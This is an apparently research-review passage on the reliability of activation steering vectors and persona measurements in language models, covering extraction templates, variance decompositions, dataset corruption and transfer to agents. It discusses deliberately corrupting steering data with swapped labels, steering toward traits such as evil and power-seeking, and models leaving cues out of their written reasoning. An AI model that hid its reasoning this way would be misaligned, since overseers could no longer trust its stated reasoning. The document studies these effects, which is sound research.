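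The templates agreed much less about individual questions. Depending on the template, steering moved between 29% and 43% of the questions in the wrong direction. Correlations between templates across questions were mixed, and the template with only worked examples correlated negatively with many of the others. This score has no sampling noise, so random variation in the answers can't explain the disagreement. Some questions move towards the trait with one template's vector and away from it with another's. In the model from the previous section, this is an interaction between contrast sets and items. It mostly averages out over 500 questions, but it matters when steering has to work on a particular question.

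The experiment tested all the vectors in the same format, so it can't show whether they would still perform alike if the test were worded differently. Braun also notes that this format resembles the simplest extraction template, which may have favoured vectors built with that template. The experiment is also limited because it used Llama 2, which is now several generations old, and scored choices between A and B, whereas most persona studies score open-ended answers.

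The seven templates differ in structure, and some researchers would regard filling in the answer as a separate method. The team wrote only one encouraging and one discouraging instruction for each dataset, so the experiment doesn't measure the effect of merely rephrasing an instruction.

### Different directions with the same average effect

To compare the vectors themselves, the team used cosine similarity, which depends on the angle between two vectors and ignores their lengths:

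cos(*a*, *b*) = (*a* · *b*) / (|*a*| |*b*|)

Here *a* · *b* is the sum of the products of matching entries, and |*a*| is the length of *a*, the square root of the sum of its squared entries. The result is 1 for vectors that point in the same direction, 0 for vectors at right angles and −1 for vectors that point in opposite directions.

Vectors built from the same questions under different templates had cosines between 0.07 and 0.86. The highest cosines, from 0.61 to 0.86, were among the three templates that add an instruction, examples or both to a filled-in answer. Vectors from the three templates without a filled-in answer had cosines of only 0.32 to 0.44 with each other. The random choice of pairs can't explain such low cosines, because vectors built from the same template with 200 or more pairs had cosines above 0.99. Braun suggests that preparing to write an answer letter requires different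 internal computations from preparing to write what follows it.

An invented example shows how vectors this different can have the same average effect. Suppose activations consist of two numbers. A vector raises the score on question 1 by its first number plus twice its second, and on question 2 by its first number minus twice its second.

| | Effect of vector (1, 1) | Effect of vector (1, −1) |
|---|---|---|
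| Question 1 | 3 | −1 |
| Question 2 | −1 | 3 |
| Mean | 1 | 1 |

These vectors have the same mean effect even though they are at right angles (cosine 0). Each vector moves one question the wrong way, and that is the question the other vector helps. The second number strongly affects both questions, but its effects cancel in the mean.

The same can happen in Llama 2, whose activations at each layer have 4,096 numbers. For small changes, a vector *v* changes the score on one question by about *g* · *v*, where *g* lists how strongly the score responds to each activation number. The mean effect over many questions therefore depends only on the component of *v* along one direction, the mean of the *g*'s. Two vectors with the same component along that direction have the same mean effect, however much they differ otherwise. If that component is 0.3 of each vector's length and the remaining parts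 are unrelated to each other, the cosine between the vectors is only 0.3 × 0.3, or 0.09.

Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026), in *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models*, make a more general argument. They consider all of a model's output logits together and approximate the change from steering as α*Jv*. The matrix *J*, called the Jacobian, records how strongly each logit responds to each activation number. Suppose that some direction *v*₀ has no effect on any logit, so that *Jv*₀ = 0. Then:

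*J*(*v* + *v*₀) = *Jv* + *Jv*₀ = *Jv*

If the null space of *J* contains a nonzero vector *v*₀, then *v* and *v* + *v*₀ have exactly the same effect on the outputs, as do infinitely many other vectors. The steering vector is then non-identifiable, meaning that the data can't single out one value for it. So even if a sycophancy vector works, it may not be the direction in which the model represents sycophancy.

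Venkatesh and Kurapath tested this idea on Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 3B, with five traits such as politeness and formality. They added random directions at right angles to each steering vector and measured the change in trait scores by Cohen's *d*, the difference between two means divided by the standard deviation. With ten random directions per trait, the averages ranged from 0.06 to 0.19, and researchers usually treat values below 0.2 as negligible. They also built a second vector for each trait from the first principal component, the direction in which the activations varied most. Its cosine with the standard vector ranged from −0.54 to 0.32, yet the trait scores under the two vectors differed by a *d* of at most 0.25.

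These experiments are less convincing than the algebra. A principal component has no natural sign, so about half of these second vectors should push away from the trait if they steer at all. The results compare the two vectors only with each other, not with the unsteered model, so a small difference might just mean that neither vector did much. The random directions had a length of 1, so adding one would barely change the direction of a much longer steering vector. When Venkatesh and Kurapath added a random direction as long as the steering vector, it changed the logits by 54% to 105% as much as steering did. So these random directions were not in the null space, even if they hardly changed the trait scores.

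Their estimate of the size of the null space has a similar weakness. It uses activations from 200 prompts, which can span at most 200 of Llama's 4,096 dimensions, so the null space was bound to look large. They acknowledge they haven't verified that the estimated null space matches the null space of the Jacobian.

The argument works better for the multiple-choice experiments. Each question there is scored with a single number, so a small change affects the score only through its component along one direction. However, *g* and *J* both depend on the prompt, so two vectors that have the same average effect on one set of test prompts could have different effects on another. Moskvoretskii and colleagues found something similar in generated text, where several ways of eliciting a persona all gave working vectors, but each brought out different aspects of the persona.

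### Why some behaviours are easier to steer

Since the choice of template made little difference to the average effect, Braun looked for an explanation in how the model represents each behaviour. The steering vector is the mean of the differences in activations from each contrast pair. This mean represents the differences well if they point in similar directions, but otherwise they partly cancel. For instance, (3, 4) and (3, −4) both have a length of 5, but their mean, (3, 0), has a length of 3.

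A typical difference was about twice as long as the steering vector in the datasets that were easiest to steer, and more than four times as long in the hardest. If the differences within a dataset have similar lengths, their average cosine with the steering vector is about 0.5 for the easiest behaviours and less than 0.25 for the hardest. Braun calls this cosine directional agreement. Datasets with higher agreement had larger steering effects and fewer questions where steering pushed the model the wrong way.

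Braun's other predictor is how well the two sides of the contrast separate along the steering direction. Each activation has a position on the line through the two means, and the separation is:

*d*′ = |mean₊ − mean₋| / √[(variance₊ + variance₋)/2]

The plus and minus signs mark the texts with and without the trait. If the means are 2 apart and both standard deviations are 0.5, *d*′ is 4 and the two groups hardly overlap. With standard deviations of 2, *d*′ is 1 and they overlap heavily. Steering adds the same vector to every activation, so it works best when the two groups are compact and far apart. Higher *d*′ was associated with stronger and more reliable steering.

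Braun describes these findings only as correlations. Both measures may reflect whether the model represents a behaviour along a single direction.

Agreement is also a poor guide to choosing a template. Templates with instructions gave much higher agreement than the simplest template, but their vectors didn't steer any better. This is probably because every pair in a dataset contains the same two instructions. Each pair's difference then includes any difference between those instructions, even accidental differences in wording, and this raises agreement whether or not it has anything to do with the behaviour.

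Bas and Novak (2025), in *Steering Latent Traits, Not Learned Facts*, found no such relationship in open-ended answers. They steered Llama 3.1 8B towards 50 targets, from personality traits to impressions of Marie Curie, and had GPT-4.1 score the answers. The gap between the positive and negative examples had a correlation of −0.045 with the trait score under steering.

This doesn't directly contradict Braun, because the measures differ. Bas and Novak didn't divide the gap by the spread within each group, and they describe the gap both as a difference in activations and as a difference in the examples' trait scores. They also used the steered score rather than the steering effect, so a trait that the unsteered model already shows would count as a success. Still, their result is a reason not to assume that Braun's predictors work outside multiple-choice tests.

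### How many pairs are enough

Researchers can also keep the template and change only the number of pairs. For each dataset, Braun built a reference vector from 500 pairs with the simplest template, then drew random subsets of 15 to 150 pairs and compared the vector from each subset with the reference. For most datasets, 100 pairs gave a cosine similarity above 0.9 and 150 pairs gave one above 0.95. Behaviours that were easier to steer needed fewer pairs.

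These figures slightly overstate stability because the subsets came from the same 500 pairs as the reference. If the pairs scatter independently around a common direction, a cosine of 0.95 in this test implies a cosine of about 0.86 between vectors from two separate sets of 150. That equals the highest cosine between templates, although most datasets gave more stable vectors than this.

When the template had an instruction and no filled-in answer, 10 pairs were enough for a cosine above 0.95 in most datasets. The vector stabilizes quickly partly because the instructions never change, so this result isn't evidence that such templates are more dependable. Ten pairs can fix the vector's direction for one instruction, but they don't show what direction another instruction would give. The standard persona recipe has a similar weakness, because all its answers come from only five pairs of instructions.

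Other studies measured how the pairs affect behaviour. In *VSPO* (2026), which uses steering vectors to help train models, the score for the steered trait, expertise, rose quickly over the first 100 to 150 pairs and then began to level off. *CircuitSteer* (2026) builds vectors from features found by another network, and tests this method on Gemma 2 2B, a small model from Google, with two separate draws of contrast examples. The vectors from the two draws had a cosine similarity of 0.97 for sycophancy and 0.90 for toxicity. Steering reduced sycophancy by 0.073, with a standard deviation of 0.003 between draws, and toxicity by 0.175, with a standard deviation of 0.011. Two draws are very few, but the results show no sign that the choice of examples has a large effect.

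*Does Steering Break Your Model?* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) compared 23 steering and baseline methods, with up to 72 contrast pairs for each concept. The ordinary difference-of-means vector kept a relatively large share of its full effect with only a few examples, while several methods that learn their interventions by training needed more. But its full effect was small. On the smaller of the two models, the vector raised the expression of a concept by 0.31 on a scale from 0 to 2, compared with 0.96 for a prompt.

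The number of pairs in a contrast set may also change which steering strength works best. When Bas and Novak steered a model towards a vegan persona, vectors from small sets worked best at low strengths, while vectors from larger sets kept improving as the strength rose. Comparing contrast sets at a single strength could therefore make one look worse than it is.

### Faulty pairs and different authors

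Drawing pairs at random from one collection misses a more serious source of variation. Somebody else might have written the collection differently or made mistakes in it. In *Understanding and Mitigating Dataset Corruption in LLM Steering*, Anderson, Oozeer and colleagues (2026) studied the effect of such mistakes by deliberately corrupting part of a training set. They used three models more recent than Llama 2 and six behaviours, such as power-seeking. They built each vector from 800 pairs and tested it on 200 multiple-choice questions.

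Replacing up to 40% of the data with random strings of characters usually made little difference. Swapping the labels, so that a text with the trait counted as one without it, did more harm once it affected over 20% of the pairs. Simple arithmetic explains why. If a fraction *p* of the pairs have swapped labels, the expected vector is:

(1 − *p*)*v* − *pv* = (1 − 2*p*)*v*

The vector keeps its direction but shrinks to 60% of its length when *p* is 20%, and to 20% when *p* is 40%. Anderson and colleagues did find that the vectors became much shorter and turned only slightly. A researcher could compensate for most of this change by tuning the strength α for each vector.

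Pairs that illustrate some other behaviour are harder to correct because they turn the vector towards that behaviour. The intended effect weakened if the two behaviours had roughly opposite vectors and sometimes grew if the behaviours were similar, but in both cases the model showed more of the other behaviour.

Ordinary contrast pairs could easily have this kind of fault. If the flattering prompts for a sycophancy vector are also friendlier than the candid ones, the vector will probably make the model both more sycophantic and warmer. Another author's pairs might mix in overconfidence instead. The two vectors could change a sycophancy score by the same amount but produce noticeably different assistants, and a test that scores only sycophancy would miss this.

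Feng and colleagues compared different authors more directly, though the authors were all language models. They had four models write the contrasting system prompts for their personality vectors, applied the vectors to the same model, Llama 3 8B, and scored the results on a test called PersonalityBench:

| Model that wrote the contrast prompts | Mean score |
|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet Thinking | 9.60 |
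| Qwen2.5 7B | 9.28 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 9.05 |
| Qwen2.5 1B | 8.93 |

Feng and colleagues conclude that their method doesn't depend on a leading proprietary model, and the scores support this. Even with prompts from the smallest model, the method did better than a simple persona prompt (8.39) and ActAdd, an older steering method (8.20).

The choice of prompt author still matters when methods have similar scores. The best and worst authors differ by 0.67 points, almost half of the 1.40 points that separate Feng and colleagues' main result from ActAdd. A rival method that scored 9.2 would lose to vectors built from the 7B model's prompts but beat those built from the 3B model's.

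The scores rise steadily with the size of the Qwen models, which suggests that more capable models write better contrast prompts. But each model has only one score, so a high score could reflect the model's skill or a lucky set of prompts. Separating the two would require several sets of prompts from each model, with a separate vector and test for each set.

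## Experiments that also change the test prompts

Testing every vector with the same prompts doesn't show whether its effect would hold with different ones. A few teams have therefore varied both the vector and the test prompts. In several of their experiments, the test prompts mattered much more than the vector, but this varied with the model and with how different the test prompts were.

### Instructions for and against the trait

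The first large study of this kind is two years old and used even older models. Tan, Chanin and colleagues (2024), in *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors*, steered Llama 2 7B Chat and Qwen 1.5 14B Chat on 40 datasets of two-choice questions. They measured the gap between the logits of the two answers, a score Braun later used to compare seven types of extraction prompt. They applied each vector at seven strengths, from −1.5 to 1.5, and fitted the results with a line. Its slope, which they call steerability, is the change in the logit gap per unit of strength.

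Steerability varied greatly between datasets and between questions in the same dataset. In several datasets, steering moved the model's answers away from the trait on almost half of the questions.

The answer format was part of the reason. The team had randomised whether A or B stood for the trait so that the vector couldn't encode a letter. The models were still easier to steer when the trait answer had a particular letter, and that letter differed between datasets. When the answers were "Yes" and "No", how easily the models could be steered also depended on which word stood for the trait. The usual corrections for a model's preference for one letter don't help, because they adjust the unsteered answers and this bias is in the steering effect. A study that always put the trait answer under B would have counted the bias as part of the trait.

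Tan and colleagues then added instructions to the prompts that encouraged or discouraged the behaviour. In some tests, they built the vector from plain prompts and applied it when the user's message contained such an instruction. In others, they built it with an instruction in the system prompt and tested it with the opposite instruction in the user's message. Datasets that were easy to steer under the original prompts were usually easy to steer under the changed ones, with a rank correlation of 0.89 for Llama and 0.69 for Qwen. On average, steering was weaker under the changed prompts, particularly for Qwen, and for several behaviours it transferred badly.

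A rank correlation compares only the order of the datasets, so it would still be 1 if a new prompt halved every steering effect. In the steering model's terms, these correlations reflect the interaction between traits and templates, σ²(*ot*), but not σ²(*t*), the part that all traits share.

The changed prompts are also a severe test, because an instruction to show the trait differs from a neutral question in meaning as well as wording. Tan and colleagues found that vectors transferred somewhat better between prompts under which the unsteered model behaved similarly, although the relationship was weak. More neutral rewordings might therefore weaken transfer less, but this experiment didn't include any.

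### Three formats for one trait

A side experiment by Moskvoretskii and colleagues comes closest to a crossed design for a persona trait. In their usual format, a base model continues a sentence about a character called Alex. For the trait "evil", they added two more formats. In the dialogue format, the model continues a short everyday conversation that stops just before Alex's next turn. In the narration format, it continues a neutral scenario as a story. Both added formats begin with examples that establish the character. The team tried only one trait because writing the extra prompts took considerable work, and they chose evil because it was the easiest to steer.

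They built a vector from each format and tested each vector in all three formats. The vectors pointed in quite different directions, with cosine similarities below 0.5. The vectors also produced somewhat different kinds of evil. Harm as a means to an end was the most common kind with every vector. The description vector produced more attacks from wounded pride, while the dialogue vector produced more harm in the name of an ideal and very little sadism.

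These are the steering effects for OLMo-3 7B, an open base model, on a scale from 0 to 100:

| Vector built from | Tested on descriptions | Tested on dialogues | Tested on narration | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Descriptions | 11.2 | 21.5 | 6.7 | 13.1 |
| Dialogues | 8.8 | 18.8 | 3.7 | 10.4 |
| Narration | 7.7 | 25.5 | 5.8 | 13.0 |
| Mean | 9.2 | 21.9 | 5.4 | 12.2 |

(The means here come directly from the nine effects. The averages printed in the paper are slightly lower.)

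All three vectors work in all three formats, best on dialogues and worst on narration. The unsteered model scored between 1.3 and 1.9 in every format, so baseline differences can't explain the pattern.

### A decomposition of the OLMo-3 results

Moskvoretskii and colleagues don't estimate variance components. The figures that follow are this report's own rough calculations from their nine means.

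The first step is to measure how far the test formats differ. Their means lie −3.0, +9.7 and −6.8 points from the overall mean of 12.2, and the squares of these distances add up to 149.8. Each mean covers three cells, and three formats leave two degrees of freedom, so the mean square is:

MS(test) = 3 × 149.8 / 2 = 224.7

The means for the three vectors lie much closer together, at +0.9, −1.8 and +0.8 points from the overall mean. Their squared distances add up to 4.63:

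MS(extraction) = 3 × 4.63 / 2 = 6.95

The next step is to find what the two formats can't explain separately. If they simply added up, each cell would equal its row mean plus its column mean minus the overall mean. For the narration vector tested on dialogues, that would be 13.0 + 21.9 − 12.2, or 22.7. The actual effect was 25.5, which leaves 2.8 points unexplained. The squares of all nine remainders add up to 19.98, with four degrees of freedom:

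MS(remainder) = 19.98 / 4 = 4.99

The first two mean squares also contain some of this remaining variation. Subtracting it and dividing by the three cells behind each mean gives the variance components:

σ²(test) = (224.7 − 4.99) / 3 = 73.2

σ²(extraction) = (6.95 − 4.99) / 3 = 0.65

σ²(remainder) = 4.99

The test format therefore accounts for about 93% of the total, the extraction format for 1%, and the remainder for 6%.

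The remainder combines the interaction between the formats with random noise. Moskvoretskii and colleagues normally test with 20 questions and ten answers to each, so each mean should cover 200 answers. If the answers were independent, the published standard deviations would imply a squared standard error of about 3.4. Noise could therefore make up most of the remainder, so there is little evidence that particular vectors suited particular tests.

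The components also show that adding test formats would reduce the error more than adding vectors. With one vector and one test format, the standard error for the effect across all comparable formats is √(73.2 + 0.65 + 4.99), or 8.9 points, which is large for an average effect of 12.2. Averaging over three vectors would reduce it only to 8.7, whereas averaging over three test formats would reduce it to 5.2.

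### What the 93% includes

The team wrote new test prompts and a matching rubric for each format. The test component therefore combines the format, the questions and the rubric. If the dialogue rubric were more lenient, or the dialogue questions gave more openings for cruelty, every vector would score higher on dialogues. The experiment can't separate these causes, so it doesn't show that wording alone accounts for the 93%.

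The size of the component is also very uncertain, because it is estimated from only three formats. A conventional 95% interval, which assumes normally distributed format effects and ignores the uncertainty in the remainder, runs from about 19 to almost 3,000. Even the lower end is well above the remainder of 5, so the result is still good evidence that the test mattered for this model.

Because the study covers only one trait, evil, the test component also combines a format's general effect on steering with its particular effect on evil. Conversation, description and storytelling differ far more than two phrasings of the same instruction do, so the figure doesn't measure the effect of a paraphrase.

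The team repeated the experiment with DeepSeek-V4-Flash instead of GPT-4.1-mini, both to select the answers used to build each vector and to score the results. After subtracting the unsteered scores, the same calculation gives about 92% for the test format, nothing for extraction and 8% for the remainder. The test format remained about as important as in the first experiment, but the ranking of the vectors changed. The dialogue vector went from having the lowest average effect to having the highest.

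The result is nearly the reverse for the coherence of the answers. In the coherence scores that Moskvoretskii and colleagues publish for the same nine combinations in the OLMo-3 experiment, the extraction format accounts for about 81% of the variation and the test format for 13%, with 6% remaining. Answers under the description vector averaged 56 out of 100 for coherence, while those under the other two averaged 71 and 72. So these vectors are interchangeable for measuring how evil the model became on average, but not if the model must also keep writing sensible text.

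### A different pattern in Apertus

Moskvoretskii and colleagues ran the same comparison on Apertus-8B, another open model, which is multilingual and comes from a different training recipe:

| Vector built from | Tested on descriptions | Tested on dialogues | Tested on narration | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Descriptions | 25.9 | 14.5 | 14.8 | 18.4 |
| Dialogues | 12.7 | 18.6 | 5.3 | 12.2 |
| Narration | 23.0 | 11.1 | 21.3 | 18.5 |
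| Mean | 20.5 | 14.7 | 13.8 | 16.4 |

The same steps give mean squares of 39.9 for the test format, 38.9 for the extraction format and 44.1 for the remainder. Both components then come out negative:

σ²(test) = (39.9 − 44.1) / 3 = −1.4

σ²(extraction) = (38.9 − 44.1) / 3 = −1.7

A true variance can't be negative, so researchers usually set negative estimates to zero. All the estimated variation is then in the remainder. This means that the averages for the formats differ no more than would be expected from the way particular vectors and tests combined, though the formats may still have made a difference.

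Noise can't explain this remainder of 44.1, because the squared standard error of a cell would be about 3.5 if the answers were independent. Each test format also responded most to the vector built from that same format. The average was 21.9 when the formats matched and 13.6 when they didn't, and this difference accounts for 79% of the sum of squares in the remainder. In OLMo-3, matching gave no advantage, with averages of 11.9 when the formats matched and 12.3 when they didn't.

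The paper describes the OLMo-3 pattern as replicating in Apertus, which is true of its main claims. The vectors again had cosines below 0.5, and every vector worked in every format. However, a researcher who wanted a more dependable estimate would need a different plan for Apertus. Its standard error with one vector and one test format is 6.6 points, and adding either two vectors or two test formats would reduce it to 3.8.

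Comparing the models also helps with the problem of the rubrics. If dialogues had scored highest in OLMo-3 only because of a lenient rubric or easy questions, they should have scored highest in Apertus too, but descriptions did. The paper doesn't list unsteered scores for Apertus, and it's unclear whether they were subtracted from the published figures, so large differences in the baseline could change this comparison. They couldn't change the remainder or the extraction component, because subtracting the same baseline from every score in a column leaves both unchanged.

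### The same kind of grid for reasoning

A study of a different behaviour produced results more like those from OLMo-3. Nguyen, Cox and colleagues (2026), in *On the Generalization of Steering Vectors for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, gave models multiple-choice questions with a cue that pointed to a wrong answer, such as an opinion attributed to a Stanford professor. Models often follow such cues without mentioning them in their written reasoning. The researchers used steering vectors meant to make the models acknowledge the cue, and measured the change in the share of reasoning texts that did so.

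The team built vectors with each of four cues and tested each vector on all four. They did the same with three sets of questions, using the professor cue throughout. In Gemma 3 12B, the largest of their three models, the size of the effect depended mainly on the cue or question set used in the test. On average, vectors built with the test cue did not do substantially better than vectors built with other cues.

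When the steering vector was built and tested on the same question set, steering Gemma 3 12B raised the acknowledgement rate by 26 percentage points on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, but by only 10 on a set of reasoning problems and 6 on difficult science questions. Four methods of building the vector gave increases of 24 to 28 points on MMLU. The increase therefore varied by up to 20 points across question sets and up to 4 across methods.

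Noise in the test setting could produce some of this pattern, because every vector tested there is scored on the same questions, which may happen to make steering look stronger or weaker. Nguyen and colleagues checked for this by splitting the test questions in half, and the relationship held. But steering worked reliably only in the largest model. In the other two, most effects were close to zero, so there was little to compare. Acknowledging a cue is also not a character trait, so the results may be weak evidence of how a vector for sycophancy would behave.

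### Saying and doing

The tests so far all measure what a model writes or which answer it prefers in one kind of task. A larger change is to go from asking a model about a trait to giving it decisions that should reveal the trait. Kocielnik, Song and colleagues (2026) did this in *Representational Control over Self-Report & Behavior Coherence in LLM Risk-Taking*, using nine ways of building a risk-taking vector and four open models of 7 to 8 billion parameters.

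They used two questionnaires and two games. For the Big Five Inventory, they combined the answers into a profile typical of risk-takers. In DOSPERT, respondents rate directly how likely they are to do each of 30 risky things. In the Columbia Card Task, the model is told that some cards bring a large loss and chooses how many of 32 to turn over. In the Balloon Analogue Risk Task, it chooses how many times to pump a balloon that earns money with each pump but may burst. The team read all answers from token probabilities, so neither sampling nor a judge added variation.

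The nine methods fall into four families:

| Source of the vector | Example | Questionnaire cells with a clear effect | Game cells with a clear effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions for the game (2 methods) | "Take maximum risks" | 24 of 32 | 11 of 16 |
| The model's own choices (2 methods) | Games in which it took more or less risk | Weak and inconsistent | 16 of 16 |
| Descriptions of a risk-taker (3 methods) | Someone who seeks thrills and adventure | 31 of 40, together with the next row | 0 of 40, together with the next row |
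| Big Five descriptions (2 methods) | Someone outgoing, careless and calm | See above | See above |

Each cell is one method applied to one model and scored on one questionnaire or game. The first family has more questionnaire cells because its vectors come in two versions, one for each game. The five methods based on trait descriptions changed the models' self-reports in 31 of 40 cells, but didn't clearly change their decisions in any game cell. Researchers who used only the questionnaires would conclude that these vectors make a model take risks, but with only the games they would conclude that the vectors do nothing.

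Steering strength doesn't explain this, since raising it to eight times the standard dose left the average effect of trait descriptions on the games within the range of the controls. When the team put the same texts in a system prompt instead, the median text from the trait families still affected the games much less than the questionnaires.

The apparent exceptions were also limited. Game instructions changed both kinds of score, but their effect on the games fell to 32% once the team removed components for surface cues, mainly the idea of choosing larger numbers. Vectors derived from the model's own choices had very large effects on the game they came from, but only 7% of that effect carried over to the other game.

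This gap can count as error or as a finding, depending on what the researcher set out to measure. If a researcher claims that a vector changes risk-taking in general, questionnaires and games are both fair tests, and their disagreement is a serious source of error. A researcher who regards self-description and behaviour as separate traits would analyse them separately. Kocielnik and colleagues point out that people's questionnaire answers also correlate only weakly with their choices in such games.

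The games cover only part of what behaviour might mean. Each one involves a single decision, whereas an AI agent may make many in a row. The balloon game is also a weaker measure, because the models put only about 4% of their probability on valid answers.

### A control that pushes in random directions

Almost any strong enough change to a model's activations will alter its answers, so Kocielnik and colleagues compared each vector with random directions to decide what counted as a clear effect.

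The controls were eight random directions for each model, added at the same layers as the real vectors and at matched strengths. The swing for each direction is the score when the vector is added minus the score when it is subtracted, which is not the same as the steering effect. Eight directions under four system prompts gave 32 control swings for each model and test.

A real vector counted as having a clear effect if its average swing lay more than 3.5 control standard deviations from the average control swing, in the intended direction. Suppose the random control swings average 0 with a standard deviation of 0.2. A vector with an average swing of 0.5 would fail, because the threshold is 0.7. The multiplier of 3.5 comes from the *t* distribution for eight independent directions, at the 99% level.

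An ordinary significance test against zero would be much easier to pass. The average over many conditions has a small standard error, so the test could detect a change of a fraction of a card. But if random directions often cause changes of that size, the result is not evidence about risk-taking. The control checks for this, which variance components cannot do, because a random direction could also produce a perfectly repeatable effect.

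The control also made models easier to compare in the card game, where one model's swings varied ten times as much as another's. Dividing the swings by each model's control standard deviation reduced this ratio to about two. On DOSPERT, however, the same adjustment made the models less comparable, so the pooled DOSPERT results are the least certain.

### Why they resampled conditions

Kocielnik and colleagues tested each method under 20 conditions, which differed in three ways. They varied the system prompt at test time, using either no persona or one of three unrelated ones: a makeup artist, a political columnist and a web developer. They injected the vector across a wide, medium or narrow range of layers. They also built the vector in three ways, for example by changing "Act as if you're someone who…" to "You are someone who…" or by dropping the introduction.

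They then estimated uncertainty by resampling these conditions, whereas many studies resample the questionnaire items. An invented example shows the difference:

| | Item 1 | Item 2 | Total score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vector P, condition A | 10 | 50 | 30 |
| Vector P, condition B | 10 | 50 | 30 |
| Vector Q, condition A | 40 | 40 | 40 |
| Vector Q, condition B | 20 | 20 | 20 |

The total is the average of the two items. Vector P gives the same total in both conditions, but resampling its items would produce a wide interval because one item responds more than the other. Vector Q is unstable across the conditions, yet its items agree perfectly within each one, so resampling them would produce an interval of zero width. Item resampling measures how well the items agree with one another, not whether the vector would have the same effect after a reasonable change to the experiment.

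In the terms of generalizability theory, the team treats items as fixed and conditions as random. This is reasonable for a standard questionnaire, which always contains the same items. It would be less reasonable for 20 questions that a language model wrote for the study, because other questions would have served equally well. A claim that extends beyond those questions needs variation in both items and conditions.

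The 20 conditions are also not independent, because they draw on only four system prompts, three layer ranges and three constructions, and 12 of them use the original construction. If construction were the only source of variation, treating the conditions as independent would make the standard error about four times too small. The team's regressions reduce this problem by grouping results from the same vector, but three constructions are still a small sample.

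### The missing 16 combinations

A full crossing of four system prompts, three layer ranges and three constructions would have 36 combinations. Kocielnik and colleagues ran 20 of them:

| | Wide layer range | Medium | Narrow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original construction | 4 system prompts | 4 system prompts | 4 system prompts |
| Second construction | 4 system prompts | Not run | Not run |
| Third construction | 4 system prompts | Not run | Not run |

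Running fewer conditions is sensible for a robustness check, which is how the team describes the experiment. But the design can't show whether the second or third construction is more sensitive than the original to the choice of layers. If a vector from the bare clause worked only when the researcher steered many layers at once, it would still look as good as the original, because all four of its conditions use the wide range. The design also can't detect an interaction among all three choices.

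In the layer comparison, a narrower range also means less steering overall, because the researcher adds the same amount per layer but at fewer layers. On average, swings fell to 85% of their size with the medium range and 61% with the narrow one, and most of this drop seems to come from the smaller total amount of steering.

The left-hand column of the table is more informative because it crosses all three constructions with all four system prompts. If the team releases the results for every condition, as it plans to, readers could do the same decomposition as in the OLMo-3 experiment separately for each method and model.

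Their published summary differs from the OLMo-3 result. On both games and on DOSPERT, changing how the vector was built mattered three to seven times as much as changing the system prompt. The system prompt mattered more only on the Big Five questionnaire. This is probably because the changes to the test were much milder. An unrelated persona leaves the questions and scoring unchanged, whereas the OLMo-3 experiment replaced both. On all four measures, differences between models were larger than those from any of the three choices.

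### From chat to agents

Researchers usually choose the strength of a steering vector in ordinary chat. Much of the surrounding text changes when the model is used as an agent, which works through a task in several steps and calls tools. Pinto (2026), in *Activation Steering Transfer to Agents*, measured how the move from chat to agents affects vectors that change how readily a model refuses requests.

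An obvious way to measure transfer is to divide the effect in the agent setting by the effect in chat. In earlier work, Pinto used this ratio to describe some models as amplifying steering and others as weakening it. The new study found that the ratio depended on the steering strength. In all five cases suitable for the comparison, it was above 1 at some strengths and below 1 at others. For one Qwen2.5 7B vector, it fell from about 10 to 0.8.

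An invented example shows why the ratio is so unstable. Suppose that steering can change a score by at most 100 points, and that it reaches half of this at a strength of 10 in chat but at 5 in the agent setting. With a typical S-shaped response, the effects would be:

| Strength | Effect in chat | Effect as an agent | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3.8 | 13.8 | 3.6 |
| 10 | 50.0 | 80.0 | 1.6 |
| 50 | 96.2 | 99.0 | 1.03 |

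The agent setting makes only one change, halving the strength needed, but the ratio can be anything from 1.03 to 3.6 depending on where the researcher measures it. (Real curves also differ somewhat in shape, which may be why the measured ratios fell below 1.)

Pinto recommends comparing the steering strength needed to produce half of the full effect. For Llama 3.1 8B, this rose from 4.8 in chat to 5.9 in the agent format. It fell from 33.0 to 20.6 for one Qwen2.5 7B vector, and to 62% of its chat value for Gemma 3 12B. Four of the five clear shifts were towards lower strengths. The one increase is less certain, because it comes from a single model and its interval includes zero when the analysis leaves out the highest strengths. The chat and agent prompts also differed by one instruction unrelated to the format, so the format may not have caused the whole shift.

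The same problem could affect the OLMo-3 decomposition. Moskvoretskii and colleagues used one steering strength for all three test formats, and the average effects were 5 to 22 points on a 100-point scale. If these effects lie on the lower part of an S-shaped curve of effect against strength, a modest difference in the strength each format needs would produce a large difference in the measured effects. The test format's share might then be much smaller at a higher strength, although stronger steering would also make the answers less coherent. Repeating the nine combinations at several strengths would show whether the share changes.

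## Personality questionnaires given to models under persona prompts

Researchers can repeat a test under hundreds or thousands of wordings because persona prompts need no steering vector and questionnaires usually need no judge. Most of these experiments check whether a model gets the same score when the test changes, and far fewer check whether the score predicts what the model does elsewhere.

### Wordings in place of people

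*Personality Traits in Large Language Models* (Serapio-García, Safdari and colleagues, 2023) introduced an early and influential design for testing models with personality questionnaires. Psychologists judge a questionnaire by how its answers vary across many people, but a model is a single respondent. To create variation, the team gave each of 18 models 50 short self-descriptions, such as "I like to remodel homes", and combined them with different introductions and answer scales to make 1,250 versions of the prompt. The model saw one questionnaire statement at a time, so its answer to one couldn't influence the next.

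One study gave models two Big Five questionnaires, one with 300 statements and one with 44, and analysed the responses from 1,250 prompt versions much as a psychologist would analyse responses from 1,250 people. Larger models and models with instruction tuning (extra training to follow instructions) gave more reliable scores.

One of their measures of reliability was Cronbach's alpha, which is high when respondents who agree with one statement on a scale also agree with the others. For a scale with *k* statements:

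α = [*k*/(*k* − 1)] × [1 − (sum of the statements' variances) / (variance of the total score)]

When each version of a prompt is treated as a respondent, differences in wording alone can produce a high Cronbach's alpha. For example, a model might rate two statements about extraversion 4 each after one introduction and 2 each after another. Each statement then has a variance of 2, and the totals, 8 and 4, have a variance of 8. Alpha is 2 × (1 − 4/8) = 1, which suggests a perfectly reliable scale even though only the introduction changed.

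In generalizability theory, the object of measurement here is a whole prompt, so differences between templates count as signal. Another of the team's checks gives some protection by requiring a trait's scores on the two questionnaires to correlate with each other more strongly, by at least 0.40 on average, than with scores for different traits. An introduction that only raised all the trait scores together would probably fail this check. Still, a high alpha means that a model's answers to the statements are consistent with one another, and its scores could meet that standard yet change with every rewording.

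### Shuffling the questions

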